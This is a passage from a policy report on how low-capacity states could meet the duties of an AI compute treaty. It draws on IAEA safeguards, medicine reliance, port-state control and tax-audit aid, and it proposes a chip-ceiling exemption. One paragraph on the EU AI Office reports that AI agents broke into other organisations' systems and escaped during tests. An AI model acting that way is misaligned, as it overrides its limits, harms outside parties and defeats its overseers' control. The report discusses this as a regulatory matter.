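Eight other states, including the five nuclear powers in the treaty, have agreements of a different kind.

Burkina Faso, Lesotho, Madagascar and Mali are very poor, yet all four are in the top row, with the strongest finding for 2023. That finding is easier to earn when a state has little nuclear material to account for, and the agency does much of the work itself. These governments also gave up very little, so their record resembles the easy compliance that Downs and colleagues describe. Their record still shows that a weak administration can accept intrusive rules and meet them when the rules require few reports.

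The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) reports that Guinea and Somalia brought their safeguards agreements into force in 2026. By mid-2026, Equatorial Guinea was the only member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty without one. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* also lists South Sudan as lacking an agreement, but South Sudan has not joined the treaty. After ratifying the treaty in 1970, Somalia took 56 years to meet an obligation that consists mainly of signing a standard document.

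### Missing contacts and late reports

According to the IAEA, a quarter of the states with a small quantities protocol had no contact person who answered the agency in 2019. Mayhew and Pirnavskaia give the same share for the end of 2021. Without a contact person, an inspector's letter may go unopened in a foreign ministry, even if the country has little nuclear material.

Nineteen states had not yet sent the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) their initial inventory or their first declarations under the Additional Protocol. The IAEA worked out why each was late and drew up a plan to help. In the first year, one state sent its inventory and another sent its declarations. In about a quarter of all states, national law did not cover everything the agreements required. In 20 states with at least one nuclear facility, the national authority could do little to check the operators' figures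 before passing them on.

Other obstacles were administrative and did not involve nuclear expertise. About a tenth of states caused problems over inspectors' visas, and about a fifth restricted or delayed the approval of inspectors. Customs difficulties affected 14 percent of the agency's equipment shipments outside the EU. Such problems can result from low capacity, but a government can also use delays to keep inspectors out. In 2023 Iran openly withdrew its approval of several experienced inspectors.

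These figures come from a report for member governments, and the IAEA's public statements give less detail. Its statement for 2023 mentions states that still had no accounting system, and authorities that lacked legal powers, money, skills or independence from the companies they oversaw. Late and missing reports were still a problem in June 2026, according to *IAEA6月理事会(議題5(c) 2025年保障措置実施報告(SIR))ステートメント* (2026), a statement by the Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna. The agency now offers some states longer-term help through its COMPASS programme.

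### Saudi Arabia outgrows its exemption

Saudi Arabia kept the 1974 text while building a small research reactor in Riyadh, although it is one of the world's twenty largest economies. The government did not have to report the reactor's design or let the agency check its progress until the reactor was nearly ready for fuel. This exemption was meant for countries with nothing to inspect, but Saudi Arabia could decide when to give it up. It gave up the exemption in the second half of 2024, and the full safeguards agreement now applies.

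Saudi Arabia has not signed the Additional Protocol, and its planned nuclear deal with the United States would give inspectors much better access to declared sites than to undeclared ones. Inspectors could visit any place on a covered site at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they were already there. The deal would not allow snap inspections elsewhere, according to *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*, a Reuters report published by The Jerusalem Post in November 2026. Critics object that the deal does not bar Saudi Arabia from enriching uranium. The crown prince has said the country will develop nuclear weapons if Iran does.

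Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, called the inspection terms "very satisfactory". He was not a neutral observer, because he was running for UN secretary-general and could not win if the United States opposed him. US lawmakers had not yet approved the deal.

A treaty on compute would face the same difficulty with states that are attracting data centres. Such a state could join when it had only a few servers and keep its exemption while a foreign company built a site for 30,000 chips. The Saudi case suggests that an exemption should end when the government approves a large project, whether or not it has asked to give the exemption up.

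### What AI agreements would ask of an ordinary party

No AI treaty yet imposes duties like these. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher and three colleagues, is among the most detailed drafts. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's main threshold, and track clusters larger than 16 H100-equivalents. The coalition would also ban research that advances towards AI far more capable than people or that makes the limits harder to verify. Scher and his colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

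The draft is mainly about the countries that make chips and train frontier models. An ordinary party, with a few university clusters and no frontier developer, would have fewer duties.

| Duty | Nearest equivalent in safeguards | What an ordinary party would need |
|---|---|---|
| Declare chips | Initial report | A survey of universities, telephone companies, banks and government computer rooms |
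| Pass laws | Law behind the national accounting system | A short act and someone to draft it |
| Report transfers | Yearly summary of imports and exports | Customs officers who recognise AI servers |
| Admit inspectors | Inspections and visas | A contact person and a procedure agreed with immigration and customs |
| Restrict training | Ban on diverting material to weapons | Power to enter a site and switch it off |
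| Restrict research | Declarations of some research under the Additional Protocol | Officials who can tell banned research from ordinary computer science |

Most of this is clerical work, like the work small states already do for the IAEA. Research is the exception. An official can count servers without understanding them, but only a specialist can judge whether a doctoral thesis would make training more efficient, and the thesis may be online before anyone looks at it. A weak administration could ask universities to certify that they do no banned research, but it would have no way to check.

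Restricting AI training seems easy for a country with few chips. It is harder if the restriction also covers its companies' use of chips abroad, because the government may never learn what they do there.

### A small quantities protocol for compute

A compute treaty could spare ordinary parties most of its procedures, as safeguards do. The example below assumes a treaty that bans or licenses training runs above 10^25 FLOP. A state could use the exemption on four conditions:

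1. All the data-centre AI chips in the country add up to no more than 150 H100-equivalents. Gaming computers and phones do not count.
2. Every January the state declares who holds these chips, where they are, and which ones entered or left the country during the year.
3. The state notifies the treaty body before it approves a data centre above one megawatt or an import that would take it over the ceiling. The exemption ends with that approval.
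4. Inspectors may visit any declared site, or any other address they name, at a week's notice.

The ceiling uses the same upper bound as the earlier check of cloud bills, which is what the chips could do at full speed with 8-bit numbers. That is about 2 × 10^15 operations per second for an H100, and a year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so the most that N chips can complete in a year is

C = N × 2 × 10^15 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ N × 6.3 × 10^22 FLOP

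For 150 chips this is 9.5 × 10^24, just under the limit. A different limit would need a different ceiling:

| Limit on a training run | Ceiling in H100-equivalents | Servers of eight H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 1,500 | 188 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 150 | 19 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 15 | 2 |

The last row almost matches the 16 H100-equivalents in the draft by Scher and his colleagues. If developers learned to train frontier models with 4-bit numbers, which newer chips process even faster, all the ceilings would have to be lower.

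Suppose a country's main university has 32 H100s and its largest telephone company has 40. The weather service has 64 older A100s, which add about 20 H100-equivalents because each is worth about a third of an H100 for training. The country declares 92 H100-equivalents and qualifies for an exemption. A bank then orders ten servers with eight B300s each. At 2.25 H100-equivalents per chip, this one purchase adds 180, which raises the total to 272 and ends the country's exemption.

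The bank's servers would cost about $4 million at the equipment prices used earlier, so customs should notice them. The electricity company probably would not, because the servers draw about 150 kilowatts before cooling, far less than the one-megawatt customers that a small state can realistically check every year. Compliance with a ceiling this low therefore depends on import records and honest answers to the survey. A treaty with a limit of 10^26 FLOP would be easier to check, because 1,500 H100s in one place draw about 1.5 megawatts.

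The treaty could phase in obligations for a country that passed the ceiling. The country could first declare the bank's servers as a single extra site and accept a yearly visit. Full procedures could begin at, say, 1,500 H100-equivalents. Without this middle step, a government might discourage a harmless purchase or leave it out of the declaration.

### Where chips differ from uranium

**Renting from abroad.** A company in an exempt state could rent 3,200 H100s in another country for 90 days and complete a run of 10^25 FLOP without importing any chips. Safeguards agreements already cover nuclear activities that a state controls outside its territory, and a compute treaty could use similar wording. But a small state can control only the activities it knows about. The state hosting the chips would have to get the customer's name from the operator and pass it to the customer's home government.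 The exempt state would then only need to read the notice and question the company. If host states did not send notices, a truthful declaration of 92 chips would show little about what the exempt state's companies were training.

Model weights can't be tracked like nuclear material because they can be copied while the original stays in place. If each weight takes one byte, a model with a trillion parameters fits on a one-terabyte drive. Sixteen H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each can hold it, so a country at the protocol's chip ceiling could run nine copies. The protocol would limit what a state can train but barely affect what it can use, so an exempt state's chip count doesn't show that it is free of AI risk.

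Nuclear work leaves traces that laboratories can detect years later. In 2023 the IAEA was still dealing with man-made uranium particles that its inspectors had found at places Iran had not declared. But nineteen servers fit in a lorry, and removing them leaves an empty room with heavy cables. A week's notice is long enough to move them, so inspectors would have to count the servers, compare serial numbers with import records, and check electricity bills.

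The IAEA has used the same danger threshold, 8 kilograms of plutonium, for decades, but the compute needed for a given AI ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, according to estimates Barnett cites. At the slowest rate, a ceiling of 150 chips would have to fall to 17 after two years to prevent the same ability. At the fastest rate, it would have to fall to two or three chips after one year.

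A treaty that needed a separate letter from every member for each change could not keep up. The main international convention on ship safety has a better method, under which a technical amendment takes effect on a set date unless enough members object. A compute treaty could update its ceiling the same way, and each exemption could expire after three years unless the state renewed it. But a lower ceiling is harder to check, just as a lower compute threshold is. If the ceiling were 17 chips, three servers in one university laboratory would end a country's exemption, so lawmakers might well lower the ceiling more slowly than the danger grows.

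The IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in 191 states in 2025, using nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Nobody does this for AI, so there are no inspectors yet to use the access clause. Visiting the exempt states would require few staff. If 100 of them each received one visit every five years, and each visit and its paperwork took two inspectors two weeks, the work would come to 80 person-weeks a year, or about two full-time jobs. Host states with large data centres would need far more inspection time. Until an inspectorate exists, an exempt state could publish its declaration so that other governments and researchers could compare it with export records from the countries that sell the chips.

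### The minimum for honouring a commitment

The estimates below are for an ordinary party that qualifies for the exemption. They use the same $60,000 annual salary and fees for outside experts as the earlier budgets.

| Task | Who does it | First year | Later years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft the law and the reporting form | An outside lawyer, for 20 days | $30,000 | None |
| Count the chips and send the declaration | One official, for three months at first and one month a year later | $15,000 | $5,000 |
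| Answer questions, arrange visas and accompany inspectors | The official and a deputy, for one month in all | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Attend the yearly meeting of the parties | One of the two | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Total | | $55,000 | $15,000 |

Checking electricity and customs records costs another $40,000 a year. Without those checks, the declaration would only repeat what chip owners chose to report. The full cost is about $95,000 in the first year and $55,000 a year afterwards. One official could do nearly all of the work and still have some time for other duties. A country that already has a radiation protection office could put the job there, since its staff know how to keep an inventory and receive inspectors.

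Besides the powers to obtain records and enter sites described earlier, the government needs a law requiring anyone who holds data-centre AI chips to report them and admit foreign inspectors. A court must also be able to order the electricity cut off if the owner breaks the treaty's limits, because a government that can send a declaration but cannot stop a banned run has met only its duty to report.

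The deputy is the cheapest item in the budget and probably the one governments are most likely to leave out. If only one official knows the treaty and that person changes jobs, the country may join the quarter of exempt states that did not answer the IAEA. A shared office inbox and a fixed date for the declaration would help the work continue when staff change.

A host state cannot use the exemption. It would need something like the five-person unit described earlier, at about $450,000 a year, and a government prepared to refuse or disconnect a large investor. Before signing, any state should also determine whether it can keep the promise on research. If it has nobody who can judge the research, it could ask for a narrower duty, such as reporting projects that use more than a set amount of compute.

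## Records of states that rely on other inspectors

Under nuclear safeguards, even the smallest state has to count its own material before the IAEA checks the figures. Many governments do less for medicines and ships, keeping the legal power to approve or refuse while another body does most of the technical work. EU members have delegated more for frontier AI, giving the Commission both the technical work and the decision.

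### Medicines

Before a company can sell a medicine in a country, the national regulator normally has to approve it. A full review means reading a long file on how the company makes and tests the drug, and sometimes inspecting a factory abroad. Few poor countries have enough pharmacists and chemists to do this for every product.

The World Health Organization (WHO) began assessing vaccines in the 1980s so that UNICEF, the UN children's agency, would know which ones to buy. It added medicines in 2001 and diagnostic tests in 2010, according to *Do we need prequalification of AI as a medical device*. In this process, called prequalification, WHO checks a product's performance, quality and whether it suits poorer countries. WHO shortens the review if a regulator on its list of trusted authorities, such as the US Food and Drug Administration, has already approved the product.

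A prequalified product still needs national approval. Under WHO's collaborative procedure, the national regulator receives WHO's assessment and inspection reports and commits to deciding within 90 days, as *What makes joint assessment procedures attractive to the innovative industry* explains. The company must submit the same file that WHO assessed.

Some regulators also rely directly on their counterparts in other countries. Uganda used to inspect every manufacturer, wherever it was. For manufacturers in countries with well-established regulators, it has only reviewed documents since 2016, according to *Registration and local production of essential medicines in Uganda*. This change left most of the inspection work in place, since only about a fifth of Uganda's registered medicines in 2012 came from such countries or from members of an international inspection network, while India supplied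 60 percent of the imports.

Regulators can also pool their staff. Sithole, Ngum and colleagues (2024) surveyed the 23 agencies in three joint-review groups for *Comparison of Three Regional Medicines Regulatory Harmonisation Initiatives in Africa*.

| | East Africa | Southern Africa (ZaZiBoNa) | West Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launched | 2012 | 2013 | 2017 |
| Who reviews first | Tanzania | Two countries chosen for each product | A team from seven countries |
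| Target for the joint recommendation | 315 days | 270 days | 226 days |
| Target for each country's decision after that | 90 days | 90 days | 90 days |
| Most agencies reported faster approvals | Yes | No | No |

None of the groups has a binding regional law, so each country decides for itself and a company can sell only where it has national approval. In West Africa, a company may wait up to two years after the joint review before it applies to a country. Agencies in all three groups said they still had too few staff, a shortage that joint reviews were meant to ease. One official answered for each agency, so these results are the regulators' own opinions of a programme they run.

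The measured times are more encouraging, though none comes from a controlled comparison. WHO's procedure for medicines led to 403 quick registrations in 36 countries and a Caribbean group from 2013 to 2018, according to a Gates Foundation count in *The World Health Organization Prequalification Program and Clinical Pharmacology in 2030*. WHO reports that countries registered 38 diagnostic products in an average of 71 days. The southern African group had assessed 333 applications by December 2021 and took a median of 12 months to make a recommendation, according to *Pharmaceutical Industry Evaluation of the Effectiveness and Efficiency of the ZaZiBoNa*.

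According to *Evaluation of the Performance of the South Africa Regulatory Agency*, South Africa's own reviews of new medicines from 2015 to 2018 took a median of more than four years, almost five times the southern African group's target of 330 days. The comparison favours the group because it mostly reviewed generic copies of existing drugs. Still, Namibia, Mauritius and Eswatini recognise South African decisions without a review of their own, and a country that waits for a slow partner's decision is delayed too.

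Faster approval would not be worthwhile if it let in bad drugs. *Combating poor-quality anti-malarial medicines* cites a 2008 survey in which 3 of 83 prequalified medicines failed quality tests, compared with 29 of 48 that were not prequalified. WHO's checks probably account for only part of the difference, because careful manufacturers are more likely to apply for prequalification. Even so, a regulator can use prequalification to help decide which medicines to let in.

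WHO's *Good reliance practices in the regulation of medical products* (2021) lists other work that each country has to do itself: monitoring for side effects, checking products on the market, and overseeing local factories and distributors. An assessor abroad cannot find counterfeit tablets in a local shop or a warehouse where the cooling has failed.

### Ships

Every merchant ship is registered in a country, called its flag state. The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea makes the flag state responsible for surveying the ship and certifying that it is safe. The ship may rarely visit that country, so the convention lets the flag state authorise others to do the work. Most flag states use classification societies, private organisations that write technical rules for hulls and machinery and employ surveyors around the world. The society surveys the ship and often issues the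 certificate in the flag state's name, but the flag state remains responsible for the certificate.

The shipowner usually chooses the classification society from the flag state's approved list and pays it, much as factories in Gujarat once chose and paid their pollution auditors. Shipping has a second check that Gujarat's old system lacked. When a ship enters a foreign port, local officials may board it, examine its certificates and equipment, and detain it until the owner fixes any serious fault.

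Port authorities share their findings through regional agreements. Under the Paris agreement, which covers much of Europe and Canada, inspectors detained ships in 4.18 percent of inspections in 2025, up from 4.03 percent in 2024, and authorities banned 19 ships from the region's ports (Paris MoU, 2026). *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025* reports that officials in the Asia-Pacific region carried out 35,546 inspections of ships from 111 flag states and found faults in 23,230 of them. In about two-thirds of inspections, therefore, officials found faults that the flag state or its classification society had missed, or that had developed since the last survey.

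The Paris authorities sort flag states into white, grey and black lists by their detentions over three years. Their method has long treated a 7 percent detention rate as the norm and allowed for chance:

limits = 0.07 × N ± (0.5 + 1.645 × √(N × 0.07 × 0.93))

where N is the number of inspections. A flag state with fewer detentions than the lower limit goes on the white list, and one with more than the upper limit goes on the black list.

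| Inspections in three years | White list | Black list |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | Out of reach, even with no detentions | 5 or more detentions |
| 100 | 2 or fewer | 12 or more |
| 1,000 | 56 or fewer | 84 or more |

A flag state needs about 50 inspections to qualify for the white list, even with a perfect record. An AI authority that rated developers or evaluators from a handful of tests would also struggle to tell good work from luck.

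Small or poor flag states appear at both ends of the rankings. Cyprus, with about a million people, is on the white lists of both the Paris and the Asia-Pacific authorities, according to Maritime Cyprus' *Cyprus Fleet Port State Control Performance 2023* (2026). Liberia, one of the world's poorest countries, has also spent years on the Paris white list; an American company runs its ship registry. Comoros, Togo and Cameroon have been on the black list in recent years. All of these states can hire the same classification societies, but they differ in which ships they accept, which societies they authorise, and whether they act when a port reports a problem.

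Detention rates also depend on the fleet. The Japanese society ClassNK recorded detentions in 16.2 percent of inspections of ships over 25 years old, according to IIMS's *Fire safety and ageing ships signal PSC compliance pressure*. A flag state that chooses to register old ships may therefore have a high detention rate even if its surveyors are honest. Rates also differ between regions. Inspectors in the Black Sea detained 9.07 percent of ships in 2025, more than twice the Paris rate (IIMS's *Black Sea MoU publishes Port State Control Annual Report 2025*). Either worse ships or stricter inspectors could explain the difference.

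The Paris authorities also rate the classification societies. In 2025, 31 of them had the 60 inspections over three years needed for a rating, and only a few fell into the lowest group, according to IIMS's *Rising detention rates and recurring areas of concern*. A society that is too lenient risks a poor rating, which worsens the risk score of every ship it surveys and can bring those ships more frequent inspections. A flag state with no marine engineers can use these ratings to remove the worst societies from its list.

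### The EU's shared AI inspector

Cyprus relies on others for frontier AI as well. The Commission's AI Office enforces the rules for general-purpose models in all 27 EU countries, so Cyprus doesn't need anyone who can audit such a model. It still has other rules to enforce. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains that national authorities enforce the bans on harmful practices and the labelling rules for most AI systems. The AI Office handles systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and those built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities can ask a panel of 60 independent experts for help.

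The EU's data protection law left enforcement to 27 national authorities, and critics have called some of them underfunded and inconsistent. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, argues that central enforcement avoids this problem. The AI Office also has few evaluators for its task, but no member state has to find evaluators on its own.

Until August 2026, the office needed developers' consent to examine new models. It can now demand much deeper access than any customer has. Under the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), it can ask for a model's source code and weights, and the same access as the developer's own employees. It can also make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are testing. In an urgent case, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

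So far the Commission has mainly requested information. In late August it sent requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). On 11 September a spokesman warned that "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

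The hardest case concerns AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that broke into other organisations' systems during tests in the summer. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). Uuk reports that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. The Commission was still assessing the replies on 6 December. Formal investigations could open that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

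Lawyers doubt that the AI Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and the agents escaped during testing. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk. If the lawyers are right, the gap affects all 27 EU member states. Cyprus, for example, could prosecute a break-in under its ordinary criminal law but could not use the AI Act to demand safer testing.

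Four months is too little time to judge whether the arrangement works. Under it, American developers have already given answers that a small member could hardly have got alone. In return, members gave up the final decision. A medicines regulator can reject a drug that WHO has approved, but Cyprus cannot order a frontier model off its market under the AI Act if the Commission is satisfied with it.

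### When a foreign test is good enough

Suppose the health ministry of a country outside the EU is deciding whether public clinics may use a medical assistant built on a foreign model. Another government's AI institute has tested the model and found few dangerous answers. The ministry has nobody who could repeat the whole test. Experience with medicines and shipping suggests four conditions for relying on the result.

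Under WHO's procedure, national regulators receive the assessment and inspection reports as well as the verdict. The ministry should likewise ask which version of the model the institute tested, what settings and tasks it used, how it scored the answers, and which answers failed. A summary may be enough for weapons risks, but the ministry cannot tell from a summary alone whether the tests covered drug doses.

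The product must also be the one the institute tested. *Improving the efficiency of the regulatory approvals of HIV in vitro diagnostics* reports that WHO's procedure for diagnostic tests requires the same design, manufacturing site, suppliers and instructions for use. The ministry should likewise approve a particular version for a fixed period and require the supplier to report changes to the model or to its own instructions.

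Another state's inspections are more useful when the risks are similar in both places. *Efficient regulatory approval of two novel HIV prevention interventions* describes how the EU's medicines agency, when assessing a drug for use outside Europe, draws on WHO and regulators in the countries concerned for knowledge of local disease. A test of whether a model helps people make a pathogen is useful almost anywhere, but a test of medical advice in English is a weaker guide to advice in another language, for patients who take different drugs and live hours from a hospital.

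The ministry can cheaply check whether the foreign institute's result holds locally. Suppose the institute found that 2 percent of answers were dangerous, and the ministry asks the assistant 50 questions written by local nurses. If the 2 percent rate held locally, the chance of five or more dangerous answers would be about 0.3 percent, so five would be good evidence that it doesn't. Finding none would be weaker evidence that it does, because the test is small. At the prices used earlier for joint tests, running the questions and having two people read the answers would cost less than $300.

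**The developer should not be the only one choosing and paying the assessor.** Before the Commission appoints an outside expert to evaluate a model, it considers whether the expert shares owners, staff or money with a developer, and whether the two had a contract in the past twelve months. A government institute passes most of this test because taxpayers fund it. But if it gets early access to models by agreement, the developer may be able to choose which institute sees a model and for how long. The ministry should ask whether the developer could have stopped the institute from publishing a bad result. A privately paid assessor may still be acceptable if someone else regularly checks its work, as port inspectors do for ships.

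**The power to refuse.** A medicines regulator can withhold approval, and a port can hold a ship. The ministry probably cannot stop its citizens from opening a foreign chatbot, but it can refuse to buy one or bar public clinics from using it. Reliance is therefore most useful for the state's purchases and for the licensed businesses it already controls. A test report cannot affect the decision to buy if the ministry reads it after signing a five-year contract.

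### Dependence and sovereignty

APACMed (2026), an Asia-Pacific trade association for medical technology, reports that some officials fear relying on others weakens their country's authority to decide. It replies that reliance schemes explicitly leave final responsibility with the national regulator. Its members profit from quick approvals, but the legal point is correct.

The practical objection is harder to answer. A regulator that accepts every foreign assessment may never learn to recognise a bad one. Its partner can run out of money, change its priorities or come under political pressure, and an AI institute may belong to a government that wants its own country's developers to succeed. East African regulators began their joint reviews by flying to Copenhagen to work alongside WHO's assessors, but later dropped the arrangement as unsustainable.

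The reply is that informed reliance is a regulatory decision, because officials choose whom to trust, on which risks and for how long, and must answer for that choice. The health ministry's realistic alternative to a foreign test is the developer's own claims, which would leave it more dependent. Reliance can also be a step towards regulators doing the work themselves. East Africa's regulators now hold their reviews in the region, where Tanzania leads the assessments and Uganda leads the factory inspections.

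This reply is convincing only if the regulator sometimes decides differently from its partner, or at least could. Flag states on the black list have full legal authority over their ships but make poor use of it. APACMed criticises schemes that measure success by the number of agreements signed. A better record would show how often the regulator questioned its partner, restricted a product's use or rejected a product.

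The health ministry could keep such a record on one page per model, listing the version, the untested risks, the official who approved the model and the date the approval expires. It could also accept tests from institutes in two countries, so that it would still have one source if the other closed or stopped sharing its reports.

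## Results of programmes that build capacity

A government that relies on foreign assessments still needs officials who can understand them, and many governments would like to do more of the work themselves. Donors have long paid for training in tax, nuclear safeguards and public health, and some now offer AI training. Most programmes count the people they trained or the visits they made, but few have measured whether the help improved officials' work or whether any improvement lasted after the help ended.

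### Auditors who work on real cases

Tax Inspectors Without Borders sends experienced auditors to developing countries to work with local officials on live cases. The OECD and the UN Development Programme launched it in 2015 and charge the host country nothing. A programme usually lasts 18 to 24 months, with a few visits and online help between them. Many cases concern transfer pricing, the prices that parts of a multinational company charge one another.

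OECD/UNDP's *Tax Inspectors Without Borders Annual Report* (2026) counts 165 programmes in 71 jurisdictions by the end of 2025. With this help, tax offices had collected an extra $2.72 billion and assessed $7.67 billion. Companies can contest an assessment, so the amount collected better measures what a government gained.

Lesotho began its second audit programme in November 2024, about five years after the first ended. In 2025 an expert helped with six audits, visiting once and otherwise working online. Some of the audits reached the assessment stage. The expert also recommended new transfer pricing regulations and changes to the rules on what companies must submit. Lesotho may have asked for a second programme because its auditors were ready for harder cases, or because the skills from the first programme had faded.

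In Eswatini, South African investigators helped the tax authority and the police prepare criminal cases. They analysed bank statements together and checked whether invoices from South African suppliers were genuine, which Eswatini's officials could hardly have done alone. Eswatini referred five cases for prosecution in 2025, and police arrested the director of four companies. The cases involve an estimated $6.14 million in unpaid tax, but by the end of the year the authorities had frozen or seized $108,477, less than 2 percent of that amount.

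Saint Lucia's programme is the closest to what a market state would need for AI. Under an international standard, governments send one another data on bank accounts held by each other's residents. Since December 2023, two Indian officials have helped Saint Lucia clean the data it receives and match them to taxpayers. After two years, Saint Lucia's tax office had linked several cases to audits already under way and was revising its audit questionnaire. It was still considering the officials' recommendations on law and procedure.

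A ministry receiving AI test results from abroad would similarly have to match them to the local banks and clinics that used the model. The tax programme accepts only countries that also send data to others. If an exchange of AI test results had the same rule, many market states would have to produce some results of their own before joining.

### Why $125 per dollar is not the effect

OECD/UNDP report that the initiative raises $125 for every dollar invested. If the ratio covers all 165 programmes, they cost about $22 million in total, or $130,000 each. The cost per programme is within the range of the yearly budgets estimated earlier for AI testing units, so similar help could be affordable for AI too.

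The ratio does not measure how much revenue the help caused, because nobody knows what the same officials would have collected without it. If an office collects $100 million from a group of audits after receiving $800,000 of help, the reported return is $125 per dollar. But if the office would have collected $80 million anyway, the true return is $25 per dollar. If it would have collected $99.5 million, the help cost more than it brought in.

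The choice of cases makes this worse. Auditors pick companies that seem likely to owe a lot, and some of them would have paid after an ordinary audit. African programmes raised an average of $23 million each, compared with $5 million in Latin America and the Caribbean, and differences in company size could explain much of that gap. The ratio also seems to leave out the salaries of local officials and the other audits they put aside.

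A fairer test comes from Tanzania, where Finnish and Tanzanian tax officials built a spreadsheet that flagged company tax returns with unusual figures. Tanzania began using it in Dar es Salaam in July 2019. Before that, officers had relied more on their own judgement. *The effects of a risk-based approach to tax examinations* (Ebrahim, Kisanga and colleagues, 2021) compared firms in Dar es Salaam with firms in five other large tax offices, and estimated that the new method raised taxable income, after officials' corrections, by about 15 percent in its first year.

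The descriptive figures show roughly where this comes from. They use the logarithm of income, which keeps a few huge firms from dominating the average.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dar es Salaam | 3.44 | 3.30 | −0.14 |
| Other tax offices | 3.35 | 3.05 | −0.30 |

The two changes differ by 0.16, which corresponds to about 17 percent. Average income on this measure fell in both groups, so the "increase" means it fell less in Dar es Salaam. The new method may not explain the whole gap, because firms in Dar es Salaam were larger and the year ended in June 2020, after the pandemic had begun. Three of the eight authors also worked for the Tanzanian tax authority. Even so, this is much better evidence than a total with no comparison group, and it concerns a tool that officials could keep using after the Finns left.

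### What remains after the experts leave

In 2020 an adviser to Tax Inspectors Without Borders (TIWB) reviewed its first years. *TIWB Stocktake Results* (2020) reports that TIWB had only "partially achieved" its aim of building audit capacity, and that the evidence came largely from officials who said they had learned something. The review recommended better measurement and a clear plan for ending the help. It also suggested that countries could pay part of the cost after a certain number of programmes.

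Some countries return repeatedly, and Nigeria began its sixth and seventh programmes in 2025. Egypt, which began its first in 2017, joined the countries that supply experts in June 2025. OECD/UNDP expect Egypt, Colombia and Zambia to start helping others in 2026. Becoming a supplier of experts is the best sign of lasting results, because an office that can teach has probably kept its skills, but Egypt needed eight years and several programmes to become one.

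Norway's tax authority has run a similar programme since 2018, with partners in Kenya, Rwanda, Tanzania and Zanzibar. Fugelsnes, Engen and Tomaškovičová (2025), in *Evaluation of the Norwegian Tax Administration's Capacity Building Program*, found that after seven years and about 100 million kroner (roughly $10 million), it was unclear what the programme had achieved. The tax authority had reported its activities, mainly as numbers of trips, but had hardly measured results. Its first formal partnerships began only in 2022, and preparing for them took 40 percent of what the programme had spent by the end of 2023.

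The partners were mostly satisfied. Zanzibar's tax revenue rose from 9 to 12 percent of its economy, while Rwanda's stayed at about 14 percent. Fugelsnes and colleagues could not tell how much Norway had contributed to either outcome. Of the 59 Norwegian experts who answered a survey, about 40 percent thought their counterparts' skills had improved a great deal, and about 20 percent did not know.

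Private companies regularly hire away officials whom donors have trained. The loss adds up quickly:

| Share of staff who leave each year | Still there after three years, out of five trained | Cost per person still there, if training costs $20,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.6 | $27,000 |
| 30% | 1.7 | $58,000 |
| 50% | 0.6 | $160,000 |

The departure rates and the training cost are illustrative, but AI testers would probably leave faster than tax auditors because technology companies pay much more. A government could require trained staff to stay for two years, but the best candidates might then refuse the training. Written procedures, saved test tasks and a deputy who has worked on a real case would limit the damage when someone leaves. A former official who joins a local bank may still be useful, since the bank has to understand the same rules.

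Skills can also go unused when leaders change or equipment is missing. After an election in Kenya, new managers took over the tax authority, and the Norwegians had to win their support again. In Zanzibar, computer training could not start until the programme bought the equipment the office lacked. An AI institute would face the same problem if its staff learned to test open-weight models but had no budget to rent chips.

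### Training for nuclear authorities

COMPASS, the IAEA's programme for national safeguards authorities, tailors its help to what each country lacks. Any state with a safeguards agreement may apply, according to the IAEA's *COMPASS*. A mission first reviews the country's laws, records, import controls, inspections and staffing. The country's officials and the IAEA then agree on a plan, and the IAEA looks for up to three partner countries with suitable experience.

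The pilot phase ran from September 2020 to March 2023 in Guatemala, Jordan, Malaysia, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and Uzbekistan. The IAEA's *Progress brief Year 1 of the 2024–2026 cycle* reports new laws, regulations or procedures across the seven countries. It also reports better technical skills, but gives no before-and-after measure of them. A natural test would be whether the reports these countries already send to the agency became more punctual and accurate.

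Bangladesh, Bolivia, Cameroon and Ghana joined in January 2024. The programme delivered 16 activities that year, eight of which were launch events and meetings with the four governments. The most practical was a mock inspection at Bangladesh's Rooppur nuclear power plant, where officials could practise the job. Bolivia's needs assessment was not finished until March 2025, more than a year into a three-year cycle. According to Xinhua, the cycle was complete by November 2026. The IAEA had planned a final report and a later study of lasting effects.

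Funding for COMPASS is less secure than funding for inspections. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* explains that the agency's regular budget, which member states must fund, pays for core work such as inspections. COMPASS depends mainly on voluntary contributions. Nine countries had given money to the 2024–2026 cycle by the end of its first year, and others lent experts or hosted visits. If these donors stopped contributing, inspectors would still visit Ghana, but Ghana might get less help preparing for them.

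Saudi Arabia, a pilot country, also helped fund the next COMPASS cycle. The programme may have helped Saudi officials prepare to give up the country's old safeguards exemption in 2024, although the new reactor meant the country had to give it up anyway.

### Reports and scores as measures of capacity

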